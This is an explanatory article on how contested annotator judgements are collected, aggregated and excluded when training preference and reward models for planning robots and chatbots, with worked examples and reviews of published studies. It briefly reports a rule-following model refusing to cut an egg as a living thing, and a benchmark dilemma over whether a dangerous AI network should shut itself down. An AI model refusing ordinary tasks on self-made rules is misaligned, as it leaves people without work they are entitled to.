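# Handling contested human judgements when learning preference-based planning models

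## How human judgements become a planning model

A preference-based planning model chooses among courses of action by using what people said they prefer. Engineers use such models when they can state a task but cannot write down everything that makes one way of doing it better than another. For example, they can easily tell a robot which objects belong on the table, but it is much harder to write a rule for how much noise, delay or intrusion a household will tolerate while the robot fetches them.

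The people who give the judgements are called annotators. Their judgements are used to train a preference model, which gives every option a score. The model is usually called a reward model when its scores guide training or planning. A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the best score.

Annotators often give different answers to the same question. Such a question is contested, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Many teams remove contested questions or keep only the majority answer before training. The effect on the finished model depends on how the model is built, and disagreement can be lost at almost every step.

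### A robot and a bedroom

Picture a household robot that can take a shortcut through an occupied bedroom. The shortcut saves *t* minutes and causes *d* units of intrusion. A person approves of it if *t* is greater than *w* times *d*, so *w* is the number of minutes that this person wants in return for each unit of intrusion. For 70% of people *w* = 1, and for the other 30% *w* = 3. (These are made-up figures, and real households do not divide so cleanly.)

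Nobody approves when *t*/*d* is below 1, and everybody approves when it is above 3. Between 1 and 3, the larger group says yes and the smaller group says no, so those questions are contested. The groups disagree because the 30% give more weight to the intrusion, not because anyone is careless or confused about the question.

### From questions to a plan

The best-known version of the pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as used for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. Annotators then rank or compare several of the model's responses, and the developers use these judgements to train a reward model that predicts which response people prefer. Finally, the developers optimise the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from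 drifting too far from its starting point. A planning model needs much the same components, with actions or plans in place of text.

A team first has to write the questions. It could describe a single trip through the bedroom and ask for a yes or a no, or it could show two routes and ask which is better. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) uses comparisons like these for written plans that people, rather than robots, will follow. Users see a problem and several step-by-step plans for solving it, then compare the plans in pairs, picking the one they expect to help them most or marking a tie. The study also timed users and checked their answers while they followed a plan, and found that the plans people prefer can differ from the plans that help them.

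The choice of questions limits which disagreements can show up. If every trip in the questionnaire has *t*/*d* below 1 or above 3, the two groups answer identically and the data look unanimous. Some teams let an algorithm choose the questions. In the original form of RLHF, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it, several predictors score the same pairs of options, and annotators receive the pairs on which the predictors differ most. Disagreement between predictors means that the data so far leave the score uncertain, and it may have nothing to do with disagreement between people.

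Next the team collects answers. With only one annotator per question, a contested question looks the same as a settled one, because there is no second answer to contradict the first. A yes/no format also hides how strongly people feel. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) note in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that developers of AI models typically collect answers on scales of 3 to 19 points. They give an imaginary example in which 60% of people approve of a policy on abortion and 60% approve of a policy on traffic management. The two results look alike in a yes/no format, but on a finer scale the abortion answers might cluster at the two extremes while the traffic answers sit near the middle. Similarly, a plain "no" to the bedroom shortcut does not record whether the person was mildly reluctant or would never allow it.

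The next step is cleaning, which covers quite different operations. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people for a study of moral judgement and kept the data of 301 after attention checks. Such checks remove all the answers of people who were not reading the questions. Exclusion removes questions on which people's answers differ, which in the shortcut example would mean the whole band between 1 and 3. A team can also keep a question and aggregate its answers into a single label or score. If it uses the majority label, the answer that most annotators gave, then the labels won't reflect the 30%'s answers in the band where they differ from everyone else, even though they answered every question.

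*Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a planner can learn from conflicting examples without first choosing between them. The planner learned to load a dishwasher in simulation from demonstrations that contradicted one another. For example, one expert might put the bowls in the top rack first, while another might put them in the bottom rack last. Each demonstration was labelled with the preference behind it, and the training set covered seven preferences with 80 demonstrations each. In use, the planner receives one demonstration as a prompt and follows the preference it shows. On a packing score from 0 to 1, with no credit for following the wrong preference, it reached 0.62 on preferences from the training set and 0.54 on new ones. The "experts" were a script, so the labels needed no human annotation and were always correct. A team working with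 human annotators can't count on either.

### Fitting the score

With the data ready, the team fits the preference model. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins the comparison 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the answers in the data as probable as possible.

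The formula also applies to sequences of actions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the usual method, which gives each step a reward, adds up the rewards along each of the two sequences and puts the difference between the sums into the formula. A preference for the first sequence is recorded as (1, 0), a preference for the second as (0, 1), and no preference as (0.5, 0.5). With this coding, two annotators who disagree over the same pair add exactly as much to the loss that fitting minimises as two annotators who have no preference. A team can therefore keep every answer and still end up with a score that doesn't show that its annotators disagreed.

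The 73% is ambiguous in the same way. It could describe one person who would pick A 73 times out of 100, or a population in which 73 people out of 100 always pick A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistician's point of view, describes the task as inferring a hidden reward from "noisy and potentially heterogeneous human preferences". The result is a single reward function learned from data that can contain both noise and heterogeneity.

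Adding up rewards assumes that annotators judge only what happens within each sequence. Knox and colleagues doubt this, and give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. The other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum, because the scrape is penalised and the crash falls just outside the clip, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose scoring a sequence by its regret instead, which is roughly how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. On preferences they collected from people in a grid-world driving task, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. An annotator who judges by regret will look erratic under a model that adds up rewards, and a team working on contested questions could easily mistake this mismatch for noise.

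Finally, the planner returns the candidate plan with the highest score, so any remaining disagreement has to end in a single course of action. For example, the robot has to go either through the bedroom or round it. A language model may not run a separate search, because the optimisation stage has already pushed it towards high-scoring responses.

Developers rarely go through the pipeline only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that production teams keep updating the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models. Repeating the pipeline lets a team collect answers it missed. It can also entrench an early omission if the options annotators see in the second round come from a system that the first round's scores have already shaped.

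### Three kinds of planning model

Systems that plan from human preferences differ considerably in what they store and at what stage they use the planner. Three research prototypes from the first half of the decade illustrate the range, and they are useful examples of each type regardless of what newer systems can do.

*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) separates what a robot must achieve from how a person would like it done, and treats the person's preferences as soft constraints in a task planner. In its simulated kitchen, getting the objects to their places on the table is a hard goal. Leaving the cupboards closed is a soft constraint, which the user will give up if it takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. The user compares two complete runs of the robot and picks one or neither. After ten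 such choices, a neural network estimates what the user wants on three points: the final state of the cupboards and other receptacles, how many of them the robot operates, and the order of the sub-tasks. The OPTIC planner can then take such preferences into account when they are written in a standard language for planning problems.

It is hard to tell from a single choice between two runs why the user made it. If the robot in the preferred run both closed the cupboards and put out the snacks before the dishes, the user may have cared about either or both. Inconsistent answers make the reason even harder to infer. In tests with simulated users, a network trained on error-free choices got all three preferences right 72% of the time when the new choices were also error-free, but only 17% of the time at a noise level the researchers call typical.

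The method gives each user one fixed value on each point and weights all the points equally. In the bedroom case, it could learn that a person prefers the robot to stay out of occupied rooms, but it cannot represent the difference between *w* = 1 and *w* = 3.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from demonstrations, for a robot that puts groceries into a fridge. Two demonstrations show where the user likes things, and a language model writes five candidate preferences in plain English, all consistent with both. The system gives each candidate the same probability at first and draws up a plan for each. It then asks yes/no questions, each time choosing the one it expects to narrow down the candidates most, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to work out how likely a "yes" would be under each candidate. It stops once a plan is close enough to the best available, averaged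 across the candidates and weighted by their probability. A planner turns the selected preference into exact positions, checks for collisions and revises the plan if an item does not fit.

In 100 test cases with a language model playing the user, the system identified the right preference 58% of the time, asking 2.15 questions on average. Summarising the demonstrations without asking any questions did so 35% of the time. On a real robot, in the most cramped fridges, 96% of the items had a collision-free place and 89% went in places that matched the inferred preference. This tests the planner rather than the inference.

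The probabilities in APRICOT express uncertainty about one person's preference, not the shares of different people in a household. Wang and colleagues assume that one of the candidate preferences is equivalent to that person's true preference, and the system asks questions to find it. If two housemates with different habits took turns answering, the system would treat them as one user whose preference was hard to identify.

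The third kind is a graphical model, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Awad and colleagues built one to model when people accept breaking a rule, in this case the rule against cutting in line. They used 25 short scenes set in a deli, at an airport security check or in the queue for a bathroom. In one, a customer eating soup has dropped a spoon and wants a new one from the cashier without queuing again. Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable in each scene in their setting. They also rated how much better or worse off the people involved would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

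The model has three layers. Scenario variables record the place and the reason for cutting, evaluation variables record the ratings, and a preference variable records the verdict. Some verdicts seem to follow directly from the place, as if participants were applying a rule, while others depend on the ratings. The rating for "what if everyone did this" had the strongest correlation with the verdict. Approval varied by degrees across scenes and did not divide cleanly into permitted and forbidden cases.

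Where people's preferences vary, the table behind the model's preference variable uses the most frequent one in the training data, as Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) explain in a three-page version under the same title. Because each person's own ratings are part of the input, the model can make different predictions for two people who rate the harm differently, but it makes the same prediction for two people who rate it alike, even if they reach opposite verdicts. The better of the model's two versions predicted individual answers with 78.7% accuracy, level with XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method. Some of the errors presumably reflect honest disagreement that no single table entry could match.

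This model predicts verdicts but does not yet plan. The 2022 version describes work in progress to convert the judgements automatically into the notation that planners use, so that a system could generate acceptable ways of breaking a rule. Because approval came in degrees, whoever writes that conversion has to decide which people's answers the planner will receive.

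## Why annotators disagree and how the causes are told apart

That decision is easier when a team knows why the answers differ. Suppose five people judge the same trip through the bedroom, and three approve it while two refuse. The votes alone don't explain the refusals, which have at least five possible causes.

Annotators may disagree because one of them slipped, for example by clicking the wrong button or misreading four minutes as one. The person would correct a slip on a second look. Removing the question does little harm if slips fall at random, but it wastes data. If each annotator slips on 5% of yes/no questions and five people answer each one, a rule that keeps only unanimous questions would discard about 23% of the questions on which everyone really agrees.

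Annotators may also disagree because the question is unclear. If it doesn't mention whether anyone is in the bed, one annotator might picture an empty room and another a sleeping baby, so they answer different questions. It makes sense to remove the unclear version from the data, but only until the team has rewritten the question and asked again.

Two annotators can interpret the question the same way and still expect different results. One thinks the robot will glide past silently, while the other thinks it will bump into the bed. Excluding their judgements is a poor remedy here because the question has a factual answer, which the team could find by running the robot.

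Annotators can also agree on every fact but weigh the facts differently, as the *w* = 1 and *w* = 3 groups do. Those two groups give different answers only on the contested questions, so excluding those questions removes the evidence that people's values differ.

Finally, an annotator may have no view about robots in bedrooms and make one up because the form requires an answer. The same person might give the opposite answer tomorrow. It is reasonable to drop that answer, but not the whole question, since someone else may have a firm opinion about it.

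### What people disagree about in text responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed list of the causes of disagreement over text responses. It uses two datasets in which annotators compare or score pairs of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

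The researchers developed their categories on 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check whether they would assign the same causes. They ended up with ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
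| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. In an example of underspecification, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes such a server, while the other displays a command prompt. In an example of verbosity, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. "Refuse vs. refuse" covers pairs in which both responses decline in different ways.

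Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports this only indirectly, because the coders inferred the causes from the pairs without asking the annotators. The coders' agreement with one another was also moderate (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An annotator who skimmed two responses of different lengths and picked one carelessly could have produced what looks like a dispute about verbosity. The 38% is therefore better read as the share of disputes in which annotators could have disagreed about length.

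The categories also only partly match the five causes. Underspecification is a form of unclear question, and the style categories are mostly matters of taste. The errors class mixes slips with judgement, because some annotators miss a mistake in a response and others notice it but don't mind much. No category covers answers that people made up on the spot or differing beliefs about consequences, which probably matter more for plans than for finished texts.

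### Disputes that a trial can settle

A car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Two annotators who both want it to arrive quickly and in one piece may still disagree, because one of them trusts its steering. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this trust into the preference formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(G(A) − G(B))))

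G sums how much better each action in a sequence is than what the annotator expects the car to do by default, and α sets how closely preferences follow the difference in G between two sequences. The regret model of Knox and colleagues has the same form but assumes that the car will drive as well as possible after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace this assumption with the annotator's own belief about how the car will drive.

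They tested the idea on people judging simulated driving. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After quality checks and balancing, 138 of the 259 participants remained, 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group without a video. The analysis also kept only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that beliefs can shift preferences, but not how much ordinary disagreement comes from differences in belief.

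Annotators' wrong beliefs about a system can also make the trained system worse. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that moved at random half the time. It scored −8.45 on average when the simulated annotator assumed flawless control and −7.36 when the annotator assumed the true level of randomness. With 10% random moves, however, assuming flawless control gave the better score, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the accurate belief. The researchers recommend showing annotators representative recordings of the system's current behaviour before asking for their preferences.

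*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* had users both compare plans and carry them out. In an interface called Planorama, 126 users worked on 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models. After choosing between the plans, users followed a randomly assigned one, with a calculator or a web search and a three-minute limit. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

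Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer the second time. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's skill from the difficulty of a task:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when the user follows that plan, and γ is how sharply the task separates skilled users from unskilled ones. A similar equation models the time taken. Each question has two plans, and the one with the lower β is more helpful.

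The plan that most users preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. Personal differences didn't explain the mismatch between preference and helpfulness, because users were about as accurate and fast with the plan they had rejected as with the plan they had picked.

The researchers looked at all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked which country originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. The favoured plan used a single search, but a user who tried it landed on an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. This flaw would have been hard to spot by reading the plans.

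When people dispute which plan will work better, a trial is a better remedy than exclusion or a majority label. The exact percentages are less certain because there were only about seven executions per plan. Some plans probably have the wrong "more helpful" label, which pulls the match with preferences towards 50%. Planorama's questions also had correct answers and an agreed aim. A trial in the bedroom could show whether the robot wakes the sleeper, but it couldn't settle how many minutes of delay are acceptable for a quiet night.

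### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Annotators may not have preferences to report at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF makes three assumptions: that annotators hold a preference, that the question captures it, and that combining answers recovers the truth. Most work on disagreement challenges the third. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check the first two before deciding how to combine answers.

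In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on such survey research to separate four kinds of answer. A non-attitude has no opinion behind it, and they recommend dropping it or giving it less weight. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information but may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a person misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings.

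They looked for these in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified only these inconsistent cases: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

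The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the reworded version.

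The paper's best-known figure is weaker than these examples. According to the abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The appendix describes a simulation that splits the annotators at the median level of inconsistency and repeatedly draws five of them for each prompt. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority label changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but the 11 come from keeping the inconsistent annotators rather than filtering them out. The 13 points are also the gap between the two halves, and removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

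The simulation's measure of inconsistency also has a problem. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it divides the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Because no one has to answer the same question twice, someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme can get a high inconsistency score without contradicting themselves. The less consistent half also rated content as less harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias in unstable answers. The filter may also remove people with a more lenient standard, in which case some of the 17 flipped labels reflect a change in whose values count.

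The repeated ratings are good evidence that some answers do not reflect a settled preference, but it is less clear how common such answers are. The main text reports inconsistency in 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but many more pairs reports 54.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### What the tools can show

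**Vote share.** The simplest tool is the share of annotators behind each answer. It measures how contested a question is, but poorly when there are few annotators. If 70% of people would approve a trip and 30% would refuse it, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the minority view will win the vote 22% of the time. Even an exact share, like the Bradley–Terry model's 73%, doesn't show why annotators disagree.

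**Krippendorff's alpha.** This statistic summarises agreement over a whole dataset:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends it when not every annotator sees every item, Fleiss' kappa when they all do, and Cohen's kappa when there are exactly two annotators. Unlike raw percentage agreement, all three measures correct for chance.

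Careful annotators can produce a low alpha, which is easy to mistake for a sign of poor work. Suppose that many annotators answer only bedroom questions with *t*/*d* between 1 and 3, and that 42% of the possible pairs of annotators disagree on each question (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Shuffling the answers among the questions would also produce 42%, so alpha is 0, even though every annotator follows a fixed rule without error. If the set also included as many questions again from below 1, and as many from above 3, where everyone agrees, observed disagreement would fall to 14% and chance disagreement would be 49%. Alpha would then rise to about 0.71, with the same annotators holding the same values.

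Asking the same person twice separates settled answers from unsettled ones. In the bedroom example, members of both groups would give the same answer each time, while someone who had guessed would often change theirs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Changing the wording tests for constructed preferences, and swapping the order of the options tests for careless habits such as always picking the first. These checks don't detect consistent misunderstandings, such as when one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

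Written reasons can expose that kind of misunderstanding. "It will wake the baby" is a prediction that the team can test, whereas "I don't want it in my room" is closer to a statement of values. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, a link that most annotation projects lose. With this record, a team can tell whether two people relied on different rules or interpreted the same rule differently. Someone who makes up an answer can also make up a reason, so reasons are not proof.

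**Reading traces.** In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read two responses to a prompt before choosing between them. They blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and their paired responses, and annotators moved the mouse to reveal it. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.25. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) but covered about the same share of the words. A trace can flag an answer given after barely reading. Hesitation is harder to interpret, because a person with firm values may also hesitate between two nearly equal options. The annotators also picked a reason from a short list, and the link between their reasons and agreement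 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

### Inviting personal views or imposing one standard

Some disagreement depends on what the instructions ask for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own views, so the data work like a detailed survey. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one standard set out in the guidelines. For example, a team could ask people whether they would accept a robot's trip through their bedroom (descriptive), or whether the trip meets a house rule that the robot must save at least two minutes per unit of intrusion (prescriptive).

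To compare descriptive and prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for the descriptive group, 0.78 for the prescriptive group and 0.15 for the control group. The descriptive group's kappa was low even though its answers matched 73.9% of the time, because about 67% agreement was expected by chance.

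Whether instructions are prescriptive or descriptive affects how a team should interpret and handle disagreement. Under prescriptive instructions, a split vote suggests that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, so the team can correct the label or the rule. Under descriptive instructions, the split may be what the team wanted to learn about, and a low kappa is not evidence of bad data. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that don't state which approach they use, because their labels then neither represent the range of people's views nor follow a consistent standard.

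High agreement doesn't make the standard a good one. Under the two-minute house rule, annotators could answer every bedroom question unanimously, but the rule would match neither the people with *w* = 1 nor those with *w* = 3. Whoever wrote the rule would have settled the dispute before any annotator saw a question. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA team that focused strongly on agreement when classifying television violence. Its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

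### How much of it is fixable noise?

Some researchers would object that all this makes too much of ordinary measurement error. On their view, mistakes caused by tired annotators and vague instructions average out over enough answers, and better statistical models can account for the rest, for instance by giving each annotator a reliability and each question a difficulty. The evidence partly supports them. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues coded, and detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the hate speech experiment. Kraus and Kroll add that pilot studies, practice rounds and shorter tasks reduce slips and misunderstandings.

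The hate speech experiment is weaker support than it first appears, though, because its detailed guidelines both clarified the question and told people which standard to apply. The control group, which had a definition but little guidance on applying it, disagreed about as much as people giving their personal views, and on much the same posts. Inattention doesn't explain everything either, since inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, according to Ghafouri and colleagues.

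Annotators' traits also help to tell the causes apart. In *PluriHarms*, annotators' education and experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompts, helped to explain systematic differences in their harm ratings. But when Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency in the same dataset from such traits, they found almost no relationship. Although their measure of inconsistency is imperfect, this result is evidence against the idea that the differences between groups are mostly due to carelessness.

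Kraus and Kroll take a middle position, arguing that how much disagreement can be fixed depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer and any disagreement is noise. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs, and some disagreement will remain even when the task is well designed. A questionnaire for a planning model can easily include both kinds of question, such as whether the robot reached the table, which has one right answer, and whether it should have gone through the bedroom, which may not. A single exclusion rule for the whole questionnaire would therefore treat a recording error and a difference in values as the same problem.

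## What excluding contested questions removes

An exclusion rule uses only the votes. If three annotators split two to one over a trip through the bedroom, the rule removes the question, regardless of whether the dissenting annotator values privacy more than the others or clicked the wrong button.

Teams use several versions of the rule. The strictest keeps a question only if every annotator gives the same answer. A threshold rule allows some dissent, such as requiring four votes out of five. Other teams send split questions to an expert and drop only those the expert can't repair. With three annotators and two possible answers, a two-vote threshold keeps every question with its majority label, because one answer always gets at least two votes.

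### Exclusion in published datasets

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each item has two AI responses and a written criterion for choosing between them. Three doctoral students in computer science independently picked a response or marked a tie. Jin and colleagues first discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. The second cut removed about 900 pairs if the 15% is a share of the original items, or about 660 if it is a share of those left after the first cut.

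Because these annotators applied a stated standard, their conflicts probably came from mistakes or vague criteria rather than from differences in values. The cut also affected only the test. For training, Jin and colleagues combined existing preference datasets with 69,000 new pairs. One language model wrote the criterion for each new pair, and three others checked that the label matched it.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), tests whether AI models recognise unsafe or unwanted robot behaviour. The researchers started from photos of homes and offices and had an image model add hazards. Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote instructions for a robot in each scene and labelled them desirable, undesirable or neutral. In a kitchen scene, for example, leaving with the stove still on is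 undesirable. People checked the labels and corrected some. The researchers acknowledge that desirability can be subjective, and say they used human voting to find the "truly preferred label".

Sermanet and colleagues don't report, in the main text or the appendix, how many people voted, what margin decided a label or what happened to instructions without a clear result. Human labels exist for 1,140 of the 2,273 actions in the validation sets and for none of the 2.9 million in the training sets. Readers can't tell whether any of the other 1,133 went to a vote that ended in a split. A split could arise over a case like one from their live demonstration, in which a model following a written list of rules objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. They decline to call this a failure because people disagree about it. Choosing a "truly preferred label" for cutting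 the egg would mean taking one side of that disagreement.

The vote is better documented for one part of ASIMOV, a set of dilemmas based on science fiction. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had three people mark 264 possible actions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results use only the 189 actions (about 72%) on which all three agreed, and the researchers note that this probably favours easier cases. They also report results for the 263 actions on which at least two people agreed.

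The appendix shows which actions the unanimity requirement removed. In a dilemma based on the film *WALL-E*, a rubbish-compacting robot finds a green sprout growing in an old boot. All three people wanted the robot to move the sprout to safety, and all three objected to crushing the sprout while saving the boot. They did not all agree about crushing the sprout along with everything else, as the robot's programming required, so that action was removed. In a dilemma based on *The Terminator*, a defence network has concluded that humanity is a threat. Everyone rejected a nuclear strike, but they did not all agree on whether the network should shut itself down. The filtered benchmark therefore tests whether a model would start a nuclear war, but not whether it should shut itself down when it might be dangerous.

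*EmbodiSafety* (2026), another robot-safety benchmark, sent 152 of its 1,697 initial annotations (9%) to experts for re-review, either because reviewers disagreed or because human experts and the model GPT-6-astra both judged the annotation wrong. The experts revised and kept 71, removed 65 and evidently left the other 16 unchanged. Dropping all 152 would have removed more than twice as many annotations as the re-review did.

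### Which questions survive

Suppose that a share *p* of people prefer A to B, and a team asks *n* randomly chosen annotators. All of them pick A with probability *p*ⁿ, and all of them pick B with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A unanimity rule therefore keeps the question with probability

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If people split 60/40 on a question, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 28% of the time (0.216 + 0.064). The 0.064 is the chance that all three come from the minority. So if only unanimous questions are kept, about 23% of the surviving 60/40 questions are labelled with the minority's answer.

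| Share preferring A | Kept with 3 annotators | Labelled B among those kept | Kept with 5 annotators | Labelled B among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 23% | 9% | 12% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 0.1% | 59% | under 0.01% |

The rule keeps more than a quarter of the 60/40 questions, which are plainly contested, and drops 27% of the 90/10 questions, on which most people agree. Adding annotators removes more of both kinds. A threshold of four votes out of five keeps 92% of the 90/10 questions, but it also keeps 42% of the 60/40 questions, and about a fifth of those are labelled with the minority's answer.

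The share of questions that survive is also a poor guide to how much people agree. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet and colleagues suggest that unanimous answers are likely to be universal, though they call a panel of three less than ideal and recommend larger, more diverse ones. Roughly 72% of their answers were unanimous. We would expect about that rate if every answer split the public about 89 to 11, or if 62% of the answers had everyone's support and the other 38% split the public evenly. In the second case, 13% of the unanimous answers would be even splits on which three people happened to agree.

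### The missing exchange rate

A much larger panel would come close to perfect exclusion, which removes every question on which the population disagrees. In the bedroom example, perfect exclusion leaves only trips with *t*/*d* below 1, which nobody accepts, or above 3, which everybody accepts.

Suppose a team fits a single exchange rate *w* to these data, giving the shortcut a score of β(*t* − *wd*) and the longer route a score of 0, where β controls how far apart the scores are. The model gets every remaining question right with any value of *w* from 1 to 3, and for each of these values the team can bring the fitting error as close to zero as it likes by increasing β. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because the team removed the only questions that separate *w* = 1 from *w* = 3.

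The training method still returns one number. For a simple score like this, long training by gradient descent, which reduces the error step by step, moves towards the exchange rate that separates approvals from refusals by the widest margin. Suppose only two trips remain. Everyone approves of saving 4 minutes for 1 unit of intrusion, and everyone refuses to save 1 minute for 1 unit, because even the *w* = 1 group wants more than a minute per unit. The margin is widest at *w* = 2.5, where the trips score 1.5β and −1.5β.

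If the refused trip is replaced with a longer one that saves 4 minutes for 4 units, which everyone also refuses, the weight with the widest margin becomes *w* = 1.6. On a contested trip that saves 2 minutes for 1 unit, the robot would now take the shortcut, whereas with *w* = 2.5 it would go round, even though nobody's values have changed. The robot's behaviour in a contested case therefore depends on which uncontested trips happened to be in the questionnaire. With other training methods, it could depend on the starting weights or on a penalty for large weights.

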